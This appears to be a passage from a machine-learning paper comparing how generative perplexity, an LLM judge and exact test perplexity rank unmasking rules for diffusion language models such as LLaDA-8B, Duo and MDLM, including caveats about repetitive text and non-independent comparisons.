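Generative perplexity failed only on the small model. Whenever that model revealed several tokens per step, left-to-right unmasking produced the most repetitive text, with an entropy of 4.0 to 4.6 versus about 4.9 for the other rules. Generative perplexity ranked this rule best, but the judge ranked it worst. On LLaDA-8B, generative perplexity did as well as DUEL, so its weakness depends on whether one of the candidates produces repetitive text.

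The 14 comparisons are less independent than they look, because they involve only two networks and three rules. If the left-to-right rule is bad at two tokens per step, it is probably also bad at four. The judge reads one text from each rule at a time, so it can't detect whether a rule keeps producing similar texts. Exact test perplexity does capture this, because a rule that produces only a narrow range of texts gives low probability to most of what people write.

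The study also compares different ways of using the same network. If one of them raises perplexity, it has made the predictions worse, and the text plausibly gets worse too. Separately trained models, such as Duo and MDLM, can differ in many other ways, so the perfect agreement here doesn't mean that the one with lower test perplexity would write better text.
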